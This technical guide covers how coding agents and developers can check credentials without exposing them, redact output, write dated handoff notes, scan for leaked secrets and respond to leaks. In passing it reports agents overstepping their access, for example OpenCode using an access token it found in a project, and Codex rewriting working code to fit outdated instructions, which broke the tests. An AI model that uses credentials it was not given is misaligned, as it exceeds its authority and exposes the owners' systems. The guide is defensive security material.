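Seeing the password rarely helps an agent diagnose a failed login. The agent needs to know whether the secret exists, whether it is the expected one, whether it still works and what it permits. It can check these things using four methods that don't show the value.

| Method | Does it exist? | Is it the expected one? | Does it work? | What does it permit? |
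|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Metadata | In the secret manager | Partly, from versions and dates | No | Sometimes |
| Identity call | Yes | Partly, from the account name | Yes | Sometimes |
| Keyed fingerprint | Yes | Yes | No | No |

To find out whether a variable has a value, the agent can run:

```
[ -n "${SHOP_API_KEY:+x}" ] && echo set || echo missing
```

The shell substitutes the letter x for the value before the test, so the key stays hidden even if the shell logs every command it expands. For a file, `grep -c '^SHOP_API_KEY=.' .env` prints the number of matching lines instead of the lines themselves.

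Metadata can show whether someone has replaced a secret. On AWS, `aws secretsmanager describe-secret` prints a secret's name, dates and versions without its value. But a program that loaded the old value at startup may still be using it, so the agent may have to compare the value in use with the one in the secret manager.

Using a hash for this comparison can expose a short password to anyone who obtains the transcript. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of fixed length and is impractical to reverse, but an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lowercase letters. At ten billion guesses per second, which a single high-end graphics card can reach, trying all of them takes 21 seconds.

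Printing only the first eight characters of the hash barely helps. They have about 4.3 billion possible values, so roughly 49 of those 209 billion passwords would match, and an attacker could try all 49 on the login page. Searching for a random 128-bit key this way would take about 10²¹ years, but an agent often cannot tell whether a program generated a secret at random or a person chose it.

A keyed fingerprint solves the problem by mixing a second secret into the hash. The standard method is HMAC-SHA256, which calculates the fingerprint from a random key *k* and the secret *s*. Without *k*, an attacker cannot test guesses. This script, `fingerprint`, prints twelve characters of the result:

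```
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import hashlib, hmac, os, pathlib, sys
k = pathlib.Path.home().joinpath(".fingerprint-key").read_bytes()
s = os.environ[sys.argv[1]].encode()
print(hmac.new(k, s, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()[:12])
```

The agent runs `./fingerprint SHOP_API_KEY`, and the developer runs the same script, with the same *k*, on the value she expects. If the results match, the secrets are almost certainly identical. If they differ, a common cause is a trailing newline in one value.

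An agent running under the developer's account can open the key file, just as it could open the password file that `check-db` uses. It can also test guesses by running `GUESS=summer2026 ./fingerprint GUESS`. A separate service that holds *k* and accepts only a fixed set of names would prevent both. If the password is weak, replacing it with a random one is simpler.

An identity call tests whether a credential works by asking the service who is logged in. With GitHub's command-line tool, `gh api user --jq .login` prints only the user name. The successful GitHub request in the vault test by Kenney and colleagues was a call of this kind, and they reported their searches for credentials only as counts and yes-or-no results. For an ordinary web API that takes its key in a header, the agent can print just the status code:

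```
printf 'Authorization: Bearer %s\n' "$SHOP_API_KEY" |
  curl -sS -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' -H @- \
  https://api.example.com/v1/me
200
```

The key reaches `curl` through the pipe, so it does not appear in the list of running processes. In three runs of Dhuri's experiment, agents listed those processes and saw the full commands of the programs testing them.

A status of 401 usually means that the service rejected the key, and 403 usually means that the key is valid but lacks permission. A timeout doesn't show whether the key is valid. A 400 may mean that the key was in the wrong place in the request, as with the FRED connector in the vault test. The agent should not keep retrying a password, because some services lock the account after a few failures.

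Testing a credential also means using it, so the agent should test only those it has been given for the task. In each of five runs Dhuri did without a rules file, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent running a DeepSeek model, used an access token it had found in the project. With the rules file, that token never reached the service, though five runs are too few to show that the file made the difference. An agent that comes across a credential should report its location and leave it alone.

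Some systems can also report what a credential permits. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT has_table_privilege('orders_old', 'DELETE')` returns true or false for the current account, and in Kubernetes, `kubectl auth can-i delete pods` prints yes or no. Many web services have no such query, so the agent has to read the documentation or ask the developer to look at the token's settings page. An identity call with the token used to delete PocketOS's volume would have succeeded, but it would not have shown that the token allowed deletion.

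### Redacting output before anyone stores it

Even a careful command can print a secret through a debugging line or an unexpected error. Jha and colleagues point out that repository scanners can miss such leaks because the output may never be saved in a form they can scan. Redaction, which replaces a secret with a placeholder, therefore works best before the command's output reaches the harness. A gateway like Roleke's filters the traffic to the provider, but the harness may still write the original text to the transcript. A filter that cleans only the transcript leaves the secret in the model's context.

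The simplest filter replaces exact values that it already knows:

```
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import os, sys
text = sys.stdin.read()
for name in ("PGPASSWORD", "SHOP_API_KEY"):
    value = os.environ.get(name)
    if value:
        text = text.replace(value, f"[{name}]")
print(text, end="")
```

If this script is called `redact`, the agent can run its tests with:

```
set -o pipefail
npm test 2>&1 | ./redact
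```

The `2>&1` sends error messages through the filter too. Without `pipefail`, the filter could hide a failed test run, as a pipe did in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues.

Exact matching fails when a program changes the value. Websites that use basic authentication, for example, combine the user name and password before encoding them in Base64. The lines below show the encoding of the password alone and of the combination:

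```
RVhBTVBMRS1QQVNTV09SRA==
c2hvcF9hZG1pbjpFWEFNUExFLVBBU1NXT1JE
```

The first string does not appear in the second because Base64 encodes three characters at a time, and the user name shifts the password's characters into different groups. A filter that checks only for the password and its Base64 form would let the second string through, and anyone could decode it.

GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated builds and tests on GitHub, has a more thorough filter. It looks for exact matches and common encodings of a secret, but GitHub says redaction "is not guaranteed" because a program can transform a secret in many ways, including by reformatting it. Datadog, a monitoring company, warns in its documentation that if a team stores several passwords as one JSON secret, the filter will not match a single password extracted from it. GitHub's *Secrets reference* advises against using structured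 data as a secret for this reason.

Splitting a secret has a similar effect, as when a program wraps a long token over two lines or prints only its first half. A filter that handles output piece by piece can also miss a secret that starts in one piece and ends in the next. The script above avoids that last problem by waiting for all the output, so the agent sees nothing until the command finishes.

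A filter also cannot match a value that nobody has registered. GitHub says Actions can redact only the secrets used in the current job, and GitHub's *About secrets* recommends registering any other sensitive value with the `::add-mask::` command. But nobody can do this in advance for secrets that a service returns in a response, such as a newly created key.

Pattern matching catches some secrets. GitHub's list of automatically redacted types includes database connection strings, authorization headers and several kinds of access token. But pattern matching misses secrets without a known format, including many in Hush Security's study. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a filter that recognises credentials by their name or the format of their value. The filter does not cover files, and it leaves GitHub tokens in place.

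Redacting too much also causes problems. If the database password is "shop", a filter that replaces every exact match will also remove the word from server and table names. The agent then sees incomplete names, and anyone who knows the full ones can work out the password from what is missing.

Terraform can hide a change that the agent needs to see. As HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.14 adds the ability to redact sensitive values in console output* shows, if one attribute in a nested block is sensitive, the plan hides the contents of the whole block. A block that contains a password and a port number therefore appears only as changed, and the agent cannot tell which of the two will change. It can read the port from the saved plan without printing the password:

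```
terraform show -json change.tfplan | jq -c '.resource_changes[]
  | select(.address == "example_service.shop") | .change
  | [.before.settings[0].port, .after.settings[0].port]'
[5432,6432]
```

The JSON that `terraform show` passes to `jq` contains the password in plain text, so the agent should never run the first half of this command without the `jq` filter.

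## Writing notes that can be checked and hold no secrets

An agent's findings about a system help the next session only if somebody writes them down. But a note such as "the database is on db.example.com" does not show which environment it describes or how to check whether it is still true. Notes can also end up containing passwords.

### What a note should contain

A note that a later agent can check has six parts:

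- The claim is one statement that could turn out to be false.
- The date is the day on which someone last confirmed the claim.
- The source is the command, file or person that the claim came from.
- The scope is the environment that the claim describes, such as staging.
- The check is a command that confirms the claim without changing anything or printing a secret.
- The voiding event is a change that would make the claim wrong, such as a move to another server.

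Recording the voiding event also helps the person who makes that change. Someone moving the database can search the notes for its address and correct them the same day.

A note about a credential gives its name, its owner and where the team keeps it, but never its value. The owner is the person who knows what the credential permits and can replace it.

### Rewriting a handoff note line by line

Suppose an agent ends a session on 12 November with this note:

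```
DB is postgres://shop_admin:EXAMPLE-PASSWORD@db.example.com/shop
Migrations are done
DON'T touch orders_old!!
Shipping API key is EXAMPLE-KEY, works fine
```

The first line exposes an administrator's password and leaves out the environment. A better version is:

```
Claim:     the shop application uses the database on db.example.com
Confirmed: 2026-11-12
Source:    DB_HOST in the application's Kubernetes settings
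Scope:     production, AWS account 444455556666
Check:     kubectl --context shop-prod get configmap shop-web \
             -o jsonpath='{.data.DB_HOST}'
Void if:   the database moves
```

The check prints only the server's name because this team stores the name separately from the password. The source matters because the name comes from a stored setting, which the running application may not have loaded yet.

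"Migrations are done" becomes false as soon as a colleague adds another migration. A dated event stays true:

```
Event:     2026-11-12 14:20 UTC, applied 20261112140000_add_currency
Source:    npx prisma migrate deploy, exit code 0
Scope:     staging; production not checked
Check:     npx prisma migrate status
Void if:   someone resets or restores the staging database
```

It will remain true that the migration ran, but a reset could remove the column it added. The words "production not checked" keep a later agent from assuming the work is finished everywhere.

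The third line is a prohibition, but "touch" is vague. A cautious agent might refuse even to read the table, while another might rename it. The new version is more precise:

```
Rule:      do not drop, rename or empty orders_old
Reason:    the finance team's monthly report reads it
Set by:    Ana Ruiz, 2026-11-03, ticket SHOP-212
Scope:     production
Check:     read SHOP-212
Ends when: Ana Ruiz or the head of finance withdraws it there
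```

For the API key, the note uses a reference to the team's password manager:

```
Credential: SHIPPING_API_KEY
Place:      op://shop/shipping-api/key
Owner:      Ana Ruiz
Scope:      the shipping company's test account
Check:      ./check-shipping-key (prints only the status; 200 = works)
Confirmed:  2026-11-12
```

Ana still has to replace the password and the key, because the old values may remain in a transcript or a backup even after the note is rewritten.

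### Prohibitions and disguised descriptions

An agent can use live state to correct a note's claim about a system, but not to lift a prohibition. If the first check returns a different server, the agent should correct the note. If it finds that nothing has read `orders_old` for two months, the reason for the rule may have lapsed, or the person who runs the report may be on leave. The agent should give Ana this evidence and leave the table alone until she answers. An agent is also a poor judge of whether to lift a rule, because it usually has reason to question the rule only when the rule blocks its task.

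A prohibition with no stated reason or source is still binding. The agent should ask who set it and add the answer to the note. A later note that "Ana lifted the ban" needs a source too, and the agent can look for her decision in the ticket.

Leaving warnings out of notes is risky, even though agents seldom check a warning that reads as settled. In an experiment, Nakayashiki removed a warning that was still valid from the agents' memory, and they took the action it advised against in 32 of 150 episodes.

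Many lines that look like rules actually describe the code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) contrast the rule "Run the tests before you commit" with the description "We use print for progress messages", which an agent can compare with the code. Developers often write such descriptions as commands, for example "Use print()". If the team later switches to another method, the line is out of date but still reads as an order.

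Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed in this way. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex changed working code to fit the outdated instructions, and in 17 of these 20 cases the project's tests no longer passed. Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness giving the model the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to give less weight.

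The earlier one-sentence remedy, which gives existing code precedence over the file, suited all 40 projects because the file was outdated in each. When a team is halfway through switching from `print` to logging, however, most of the code is old and the file contains the newer decision, so the same sentence would lead the agent to write more old-style code. A dated line such as "New code uses logging (decided 2026-10-20, SHOP-198); older modules still use print" gives the agent instructions for both cases.

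### What to store and what to look up

Whether to store a fact depends mainly on how fast it changes and how much effort it takes to read it again. If a fact changes at random, on average once every T days, the chance that it has changed after t days is 1 − e^(−t/T). This is a rough estimate of p, the chance that a record is wrong, which the earlier calculation uses to decide when to check. The rates below are invented but plausible.

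| Fact | Changes about every | Changed after a week | Changed after 90 days | Cost of a fresh read | What to write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied migrations | 5 days | 75% | Nearly 100% | Seconds | The command |
| Result of a load test | 2 weeks | 39% | Nearly 100% | Two hours | The result, date and release |
| Owner of a system | 18 months | 1% | 15% | A message to a colleague | The name and date |
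| Test command | 2 years | 1% | 12% | A few tool calls | The command |
| Which account is production | 10 years | 0.2% | 2% | A message to a colleague | The account number |

An agent could work out the test command, but nearly every task uses it, so storing it saves work each time. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about 5.8 tool calls per task with a correct test command, and 7.8 with an outdated one or none. Correcting the outdated line therefore saved two calls, while deleting it saved none. The study also tested an outdated procedure, and agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after that line was deleted. An agent that finds a stale line should correct it if it can.

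### What research has found about instruction files

Developers mostly use instruction files to explain how the code works. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public repositories and classified a sample of 332 by hand. Testing instructions appeared in 75.9% of the sample, details of how to write the code in 70.8% and architecture descriptions in 68.1%. Only 38.9% covered configuration and environments, and 14.8% covered security.

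The files also tend to grow. Of 100 later changes the researchers inspected, 66 added instructions and 19 removed some. An outdated line can easily survive such edits. The three outdated lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had survived 2, 4 and 13 later edits of their files.

Having an instruction file does not reliably help an agent finish a task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 new tasks from repositories whose developers had written an instruction file. It compared runs with no file, with a file the agent generated and, for the new tasks, with the developers' file.

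Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the older tasks and 2% on the new ones, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Developers' files did better than generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is weak. Generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

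The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant code sooner, which fits the table above, because an agent can list folders in seconds. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the README lacks, such as unusual conventions.

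*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness in three Python repositories, though it could not rule out an effect smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. Loading context selectively did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite. Both studies measured whether the agent's code was correct, so they cannot show whether a note would stop an agent from deleting the wrong database.

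In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) searched the instruction files of 100 popular repositories for six common faults drawn from 14 articles of advice. They used a language model, line counts and commit counts, and one researcher reviewed what the model flagged. They did not include exposed keys among the faults because that problem is not specific to coding agents.

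| Fault | Files |
|---|---|
| Repeats style rules that another program already enforces | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Includes instructions that only a few tasks need | 29 |
| Has never changed since its creation | 24 |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 16 |
| Refers to documents without explaining them | 14 |

91 files had at least one fault, but the study did not measure whether the faults did any harm. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of a file's length on success, so the 200-line limit has little experimental support. The 24 unchanged files are more worrying, because all their projects remained active and two had more than 1,500 later commits. In one of the contradictory files, two lines named different folders for new components. If each line had been dated, an agent could have seen which was newer.

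### Notes in Copilot, Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents also write notes of their own, and the three main products store different things with them.

| Product | Default | Stored with a note | Documented check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | On for individual subscribers, off for organisations | Citations, a reason and a timestamp | The agent opens the cited code |
| Claude Code | On in local sessions | The type of note and the time of the last write | None |
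| Codex | Off | Supporting evidence from earlier sessions | None |

Copilot's notes come closest to the format above. In GitHub's example, a note records that the API's version number must match in three files, cites the line in each and explains what breaks if they differ. If the cited lines contradict the note, the agent's prompt tells it to save a corrected version. If the lines support a useful note, the agent should save it again, which renews its timestamp.

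GitHub tested this by planting false notes whose citations pointed to irrelevant or missing code. It reports that agents found the contradiction in every case, but doesn't give the number of cases. A citation to a missing line is also easy to catch. A harder test would use a note whose cited line still exists but no longer has any effect.

GitHub also compared agents with and without memory in ordinary use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. This is good evidence that memory is useful, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the citations, because no group had memory without them. Individual subscribers have had memory on by default since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

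Copilot deletes notes that go unused for 28 days, which suits facts about code but not prohibitions that rarely apply. A rule about the year-end accounts could be deleted long before December, so it belongs in the instruction file. OpenAI similarly advises keeping rules that Codex must always follow in AGENTS.md or other checked-in documentation.

Claude Code's timestamp is weaker evidence than Copilot's. It records only when Claude last wrote the file, although Anthropic presents it as showing how current a fact is. Correcting a spelling mistake makes an old claim look new, so a note needs a separate date of confirmation. Claude Code also reminds the agent to merge or drop stale entries when the index is nearly full, regardless of how old the entries are. The audit command for instruction files doesn't cover these notes by default.

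OpenAI warns against storing secrets in memory, but Anthropic's page on memory has no such warning. Codex can also leave sessions that used web search or MCP tools out of its memory. This makes it harder for a malicious web page to plant a note, but it discards anything the agent learned from a database through those tools.

Microsoft describes an experimental VS Code option that stores Copilot's notes about a repository in the project folder. Colleagues can review these notes like any other file, but a developer can also commit one that contains a password.

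None of the three products documents a separate field for the environment or for a command that confirms the note. A team can ask for both in its instruction file: "When you save a note about a system, include the date, source, environment and a read-only command that confirms it. Never write a credential's value."

### Whether longer notes are worth the cost

The rewritten handoff note is about six times as long as the original, and the agent rereads it at every model call. If each full note adds 100 tokens, twenty add 2,000. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, Sonnet used about 152,000 tokens per task with the correct test command, counting text again each time the model reread it. At about seven model calls per task, the twenty longer notes would add 14,000 tokens, or about 9%. The cost would usually rise by less than that because providers charge less for cached text.

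When the notes contained a single wrong line, the outdated test command, Sonnet used 43,000 more tokens per task, although the difference was not statistically significant. The agent can also keep a one-line version of each claim in an index and the rest in a separate file. In CLAUDE.md, a developer can put the source and the check in an HTML comment, which Claude Code removes before loading the file. The details then use no tokens, but the agent sees them only if it opens the file itself, so the reason for a prohibition should stay outside the comment.

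The more serious objection is that agents may ignore the extra fields. Nakayashiki's agents did not find the stale warning even when dates were shown, and the agents in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues never reopened the instruction file before using an outdated path. Nobody appears to have tested the full format on coding agents. GitHub's result suggests that agents will check a note if their prompt tells them to and the note shows where to look. A team should therefore state when to check, for example "before any command that deletes data".

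Because the check is a command, a team can also have a scheduled program run it every night, compare the output with the expected value and report any difference to the note's owner, so that checking doesn't depend on the agent's choice. But if the program took its commands directly from the notes, anyone who can edit them could make it run any command. It should therefore take commands only from a file that people have reviewed, and run them with a read-only credential.

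## Finding leaked secrets and ending their use

Careful note-taking keeps new passwords out of an agent's files, but most teams have older settings files, transcripts and commits that may contain some. A secret scanner, a program that searches text for credentials, can find some of them. The developer then has to revoke each secret found, because a stranger could still use it.

### How scanners recognise a secret

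The most reliable sign of a secret is a distinctive format. Many AWS access key IDs start with `AKIA`, for example, and GitLab's personal tokens start with `glpat-`. A scanner that looks for these prefixes raises few false alarms but finds only the types of secret on its list.

Other keys have no prefix but consist of random characters, so scanners also measure randomness, usually with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. In `summer2026`, m and 2 each make up a fifth of the string and six other characters a tenth each, which gives 2.9 bits per character. A random 40-character key made of letters, digits and two symbols scores about 4.8. The word `configuration` scores 3.2, so a threshold low enough to catch `summer2026` would also flag ordinary words.

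Scanners also check the surrounding words, such as `password` or `token` before an equals sign, but manuals and test files contain many such lines with harmless values.

Finally, a scanner can try the candidate on the service that issued it, as the open-source scanner TruffleHog does for many types of key. A successful login is strong evidence, but the scanner has to know the service and reach it, and it often can't reach a company's internal database. According to Hacker Noob Tips' *AI Coding Tools Are Doubling Secret Leak Rates*, a second-hand summary of GitGuardian's 2026 report, a team that prioritized only secrets confirmed this way would miss 46% of the critical ones.

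All four methods can miss a password inside an approved command. In `PGPASSWORD='summer2026' psql -h db.example.com`, the password has no prefix and little randomness. Many rules that match names like `PGPASSWORD` also require a minimum randomness. The settings file stores the whole command as one item in a list, so a rule that matches a field called "password" finds nothing. To test the password, the scanner would have to work out the server and user name from the rest of the command.

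Apiiro gives the same explanation in Cybernews' *Thousands of secrets are slipping into GitHub through AI coding agents*. It says scanners mostly miss passwords after `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` and `mysql -p`, and access tokens in `curl` commands.

### What a second scanner adds

Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 public settings files in which it had found secrets. According to iTnews, gitleaks flagged 564 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. These figures imply that at least one scanner flagged 907 files and both flagged 300.

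| Flagged by | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both scanners | 300 | 27% |
| gitleaks only | 264 | 24% |
| TruffleHog only | 343 | 31% |
| Neither | 215 | 19% |

Each scanner alone caught little more than half of the files, while the two together caught 81%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 238 files, close to the actual 215. So the two scanners mostly miss different files, and a team that already uses one can catch many more by adding the other. A third scanner of the same kind would probably add less, because the remaining files are likely to contain ordinary-looking passwords, which none of these methods detect well.

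The true hit rate may be lower than 81%. Apiiro's own search produced the list of 1,122 files, so the list leaves out any secret that Apiiro missed. A file also counts as a success even if the scanner found only one of several passwords in it. The result covers only one type of file, in which most secrets sit inside commands. Both scanners may do better on source code, where more secrets have a known format.

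A second scanner also brings more false alarms. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran both scanners on ten popular repositories and counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from gitleaks. Nearly half of them came from one project, Kubernetes. A settings file is short, so running both scanners on it should add little work. On a large codebase, a developer who has to dismiss hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

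### Detectors based on language models

A language model can read the text around a possible secret and recognise, for instance, that a key is an example in a manual. The Argus paper describes a detector that uses GPT-4o this way. The detector first checks the string for placeholders and impossible formats, then examines the surrounding text, and then examines other files in the project that refer to the key.

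Wang, Li and colleagues tested Argus on 57 real secrets and 40 false ones. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was 96.36%, and its recall (the share of real secrets it found) was 94.64%. These figures correspond to about three missed secrets and two false alarms. Because the test set was small, one more miss would have lowered recall by nearly two points.

Argus's precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because real secrets made up more than half of the test cases but fewer than 3.4% of the 2,000 randomly chosen TruffleHog alarms that the researchers reviewed. In 1,000 such alarms, Argus would confirm about 32 of the roughly 34 real secrets. If it wrongly confirmed one harmless case in twenty, as in the test, it would also confirm about 48 of the other 966. Only 40% of its alarms would then be right, but a person would have 80 alarms to review instead of 1,000.

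The recall figure is more seriously limited for agents' files because the test cases came from a TruffleHog scan, so they include no secret that TruffleHog missed. They don't test whether Argus would find the passwords in Apiiro's 215 files. A detector that uses an outside company's model also sends that company every candidate, including the real secrets.

Smaller models can avoid this by running on a team's own build server. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) uses BERT and GPT-2, two older models that take up 1.34GB and 6GB. The model converts each string to a list of numbers, which a small classifier uses to assign the string to one of eight credential types. On CredData, a public test set, this improved on the best earlier method by 13% in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. None of the eight types is "harmless text",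 so the score may partly reflect how well the classifier tells one kind of secret from another.

### When to scan

An early scan can stop a secret from spreading, while a later one covers more kinds of files.

| When | What to scan | What the scan can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before a command runs | The text of the command | Passwords in a form that no rule lists |
| Before a commit | File names and changed lines | Commits from a machine without the scan |
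| At the push | New commits, on the server | Passwords without a known format |
| Before publishing | The finished package or image | Versions already published |
| Every week or so | Transcripts, memory files and settings | Deleted files and output that no program stored |

To keep a password out of the settings file, the scan has to run before the developer sees the permission prompt. Claude Code can run a hook before each shell command and cancel the command if the hook returns exit code 2. This one looks for the four forms that Apiiro lists:

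```
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import json, re, sys
command = json.load(sys.stdin)["tool_input"].get("command", "")
forms = r"(PGPASSWORD=|sshpass -p ?|mysql.* -p|Bearer )"
if re.search(forms + r"['\"]?[^\s'\"$%]", command):
    print("Use a variable, not a literal password.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The second pattern lets `PGPASSWORD="$DB_PASSWORD"` through because a dollar sign follows the quotation mark. The hook protects only the settings file, so if the model wrote a literal password in the command, that password is already in the context and the transcript.

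Checking file names before a commit is more reliable than checking file contents, because it doesn't depend on what the password looks like. ironPeak recommends a Git hook that rejects commits containing files from `.claude/`, `.cursor/` or `.continue/`. Rejecting all of `.claude/` also blocks settings a team shares on purpose, so many teams will prefer to block only `settings.local.json`. Git doesn't copy hooks when somebody clones a project, and `git commit --no-verify` skips this hook.

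ironPeak also gives a command that adds the three folders to the developer's personal ignore list. In Bash, the command writes them as a single line containing the characters `\n`, which matches none of the folders. The next command then makes Git use this list instead of its default one, where Claude Code may have put its own rule. A developer who follows the advice in Bash can therefore end up with less protection than before, and should confirm the result with `git check-ignore -v`.

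A scan on the server applies to everyone who pushes. In 2024 GitHub began scanning every push to a public repository by default, according to OpenNET's *GitHub включил по умолчанию систему защиты от утечек токенов к API*. To limit false alarms, the scan looks only for token types it can identify with certainty, from more than 180 services, so it misses ordinary database passwords. Developers can also override a block by marking it as a mistake.

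On GitLab's paid plans, a push rule can reject the settings file by name. The rule checks only newly added files, so it won't block new passwords in a settings file that the project already tracks. If a team sets the rule for a group of projects, it applies only to projects created afterwards. Teams should therefore remove existing copies of the file first, then set the rule on each older project.

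SecurityBrief US advises developers to inspect the finished archive before publishing a package, even if the project lists its files in `package.json`. It also recommends reviewing versions published while Claude Code was in use. In a container image, a file deleted in a later build step remains in the layer that added it, so a scan for secrets has to cover every layer.

`gitleaks dir ~/.claude --redact -v` scans transcripts and memory files and lists the findings without their values. If an agent runs the scan, `--redact` is essential, because without it every secret the scan finds enters the agent's context. TruffleHog tests credentials by logging in with them, so a developer should decide whether to run those tests.

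Scans can't find a secret in output that was never stored. If transcripts are off and the agent prints its environment variables, the laptop may keep no record of the output, but the model's provider has still received the values. A developer who knows this happened should treat it as a leak, even if every scan finds nothing.

### Why deleting the secret is not enough

Hush Security examined up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 MCP configurations to see how often deleted secrets survive in the Git history. In 243 of them (3.2%), a secret was gone from the current file but remained in the history, Help Net Security reports. The real share is probably higher, because GitHub's search covers only files that still exist and the researchers checked no more than seven earlier versions. Hush also found that 24% of the literal credentials were of types that have broad access and never expire, so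 a credential stolen from an old commit may still work.

Apiiro's figures on secrets in Claude Code's settings files support this. GitLab reports that hundreds of the secrets remained only in the version history, in files the owners had deleted. According to Infobae, Apiiro also found 211 public copies of affected projects, which keep the secrets whatever the original owner does.

Rewriting a repository's Git history doesn't reliably remove a secret. In 2024 the security company Aqua scanned more than 50,000 public repositories and found that hosting services keep commits developers have overwritten or deleted. According to Help Net Security's *Developer errors lead to long-term exposure of sensitive data in Git repos* (2024), scanners that examine only what `git clone` downloads miss almost 18% of secrets for this reason. The live credentials Aqua found included a Mozilla token that gave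 access to information about security vulnerabilities in Firefox.

Even so, many developers delete a secret and leave it valid. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2024* reports that 90% of valid exposed secrets still worked five days later, even though the company had notified the person responsible. For container images, the security company Flare found that about a quarter of the developers who had leaked a secret removed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Docker Hub Images Leak Auth Keys*. Removing a secret doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

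A laptop can hold many copies of a secret too. In the second Shai-Hulud attack, GitGuardian found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 distinct secrets on 6,943 machines, according to Hacker Noob Tips. Each secret appeared about nine times on average, so deleting the copy a scanner reported would usually leave others.

### What to do after a leak

The developer should revoke and replace a leaked credential before cleaning any files. To avoid an outage, the developer can issue a new credential, switch every program to it and then revoke the old one. If the leaked credential is already public, revoking it at once and accepting a short outage is usually better. An agent can help by listing the programs that use the credential, but a person should decide when to revoke it.

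Apiiro advises replacing every credential that the file has ever contained. The current version may list two passwords while the history holds ten more.

The developer then has to confirm that the service refuses the old credential. For the shop's database, with the old password in a variable:

```
PGPASSWORD="$OLD_PASSWORD" psql -h db.example.com -U shop_admin \
  -d shop -c 'SELECT 1'
FATAL:  password authentication failed for user "shop_admin"
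```

The test should run from outside the database server, because PostgreSQL is sometimes set to accept local connections without checking the password. An intruder who is already connected stays connected until an administrator closes the session with `pg_terminate_backend`.

The next step is to find out whether anyone used the credential while it was exposed. That period starts when the secret first became readable, which may be months before the scan. Git can find the date without printing the value:

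```
git log --all --reverse --date=short --format='%h %ad' -S"$OLD_PASSWORD"
3f9c2d1 2026-03-02
b81e07a 2026-06-19
```

These are the commits that changed how often the password appears, so somebody added it on 2 March and removed it on 19 June. If the project was public, the review has to cover the whole period from 2 March until the service began to refuse the password. For an AWS key, the CloudTrail search from the volume example also accepts an access key ID. By default it covers 90 days and leaves out reads of stored files, so an empty result is weak evidence that nobody used the key.

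Reviewers should look for new accounts and keys as well as stolen data. A thief who had administrator access for an hour may have created a second credential, which will still work after the first one is revoked.

The last step is cleanup. The developer deletes every allow rule that contains a secret, stops Git from tracking the settings file with `git rm --cached`, and adds the file to the project's `.gitignore`. Transcripts, memory files, packages and images may contain other copies. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so an old key can remain in a backup after the developer corrects the original.

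Rewriting the Git history is worth the trouble when the leaked file also contains something that nobody can revoke, such as customers' personal data. A password that no service accepts does little harm in an old commit. Rewriting changes the identifiers of later commits, forces colleagues to replace their copies, and fails if one of them pushes the old history back.

### Testing a set-up with marker credentials

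A developer can find out where an agent leaves secrets before giving it a real one. The developer plants a marker, a unique value that grants access to nothing important, then has the agent run ordinary tasks and searches every place where the value might turn up.

A good marker is the password of an empty database on the developer's own machine, because the agent's tasks will fail at once without a working credential. `openssl rand -hex 12` generates a suitable 24-character value. The developer puts different markers in the .env file, an environment variable and the MCP configuration, so that they can trace any copy to its source.

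The tasks should resemble normal work, such as adding a column, fixing a test or writing a handoff note. At least one should include a failure like the broken connection in the `orders_old` example, which the developer could cause by stopping the database halfway through the task.

After each session, this script, `find-marker`, lists the files that contain the marker:

```
#!/usr/bin/env python3
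import base64, pathlib, sys
marker = pathlib.Path(sys.argv[1]).read_text().strip().encode()
forms = [marker] + [base64.b64encode(b"x" * i + marker)[4:-4]
                    for i in range(3)]
for folder in sys.argv[2:]:
    for p in pathlib.Path(folder).rglob("*"):
        if p.is_file() and any(f in p.read_bytes() for f in forms):
            print(p)
```

The three extra forms cover the marker's possible positions inside a longer Base64 string, which defeated the simple redaction filter described earlier. The developer runs the script in a separate terminal, giving it a file that holds the marker and the folders to search:

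```
./find-marker ~/marker-env ~/.claude ~/projects/shop
```

If the result doesn't include the .env file where the developer planted the marker, the search is broken. Git compresses its history, so the script can't find markers in old commits, and the developer has to look for those with `git log -S`. The developer also has to unpack packages and images before searching them.

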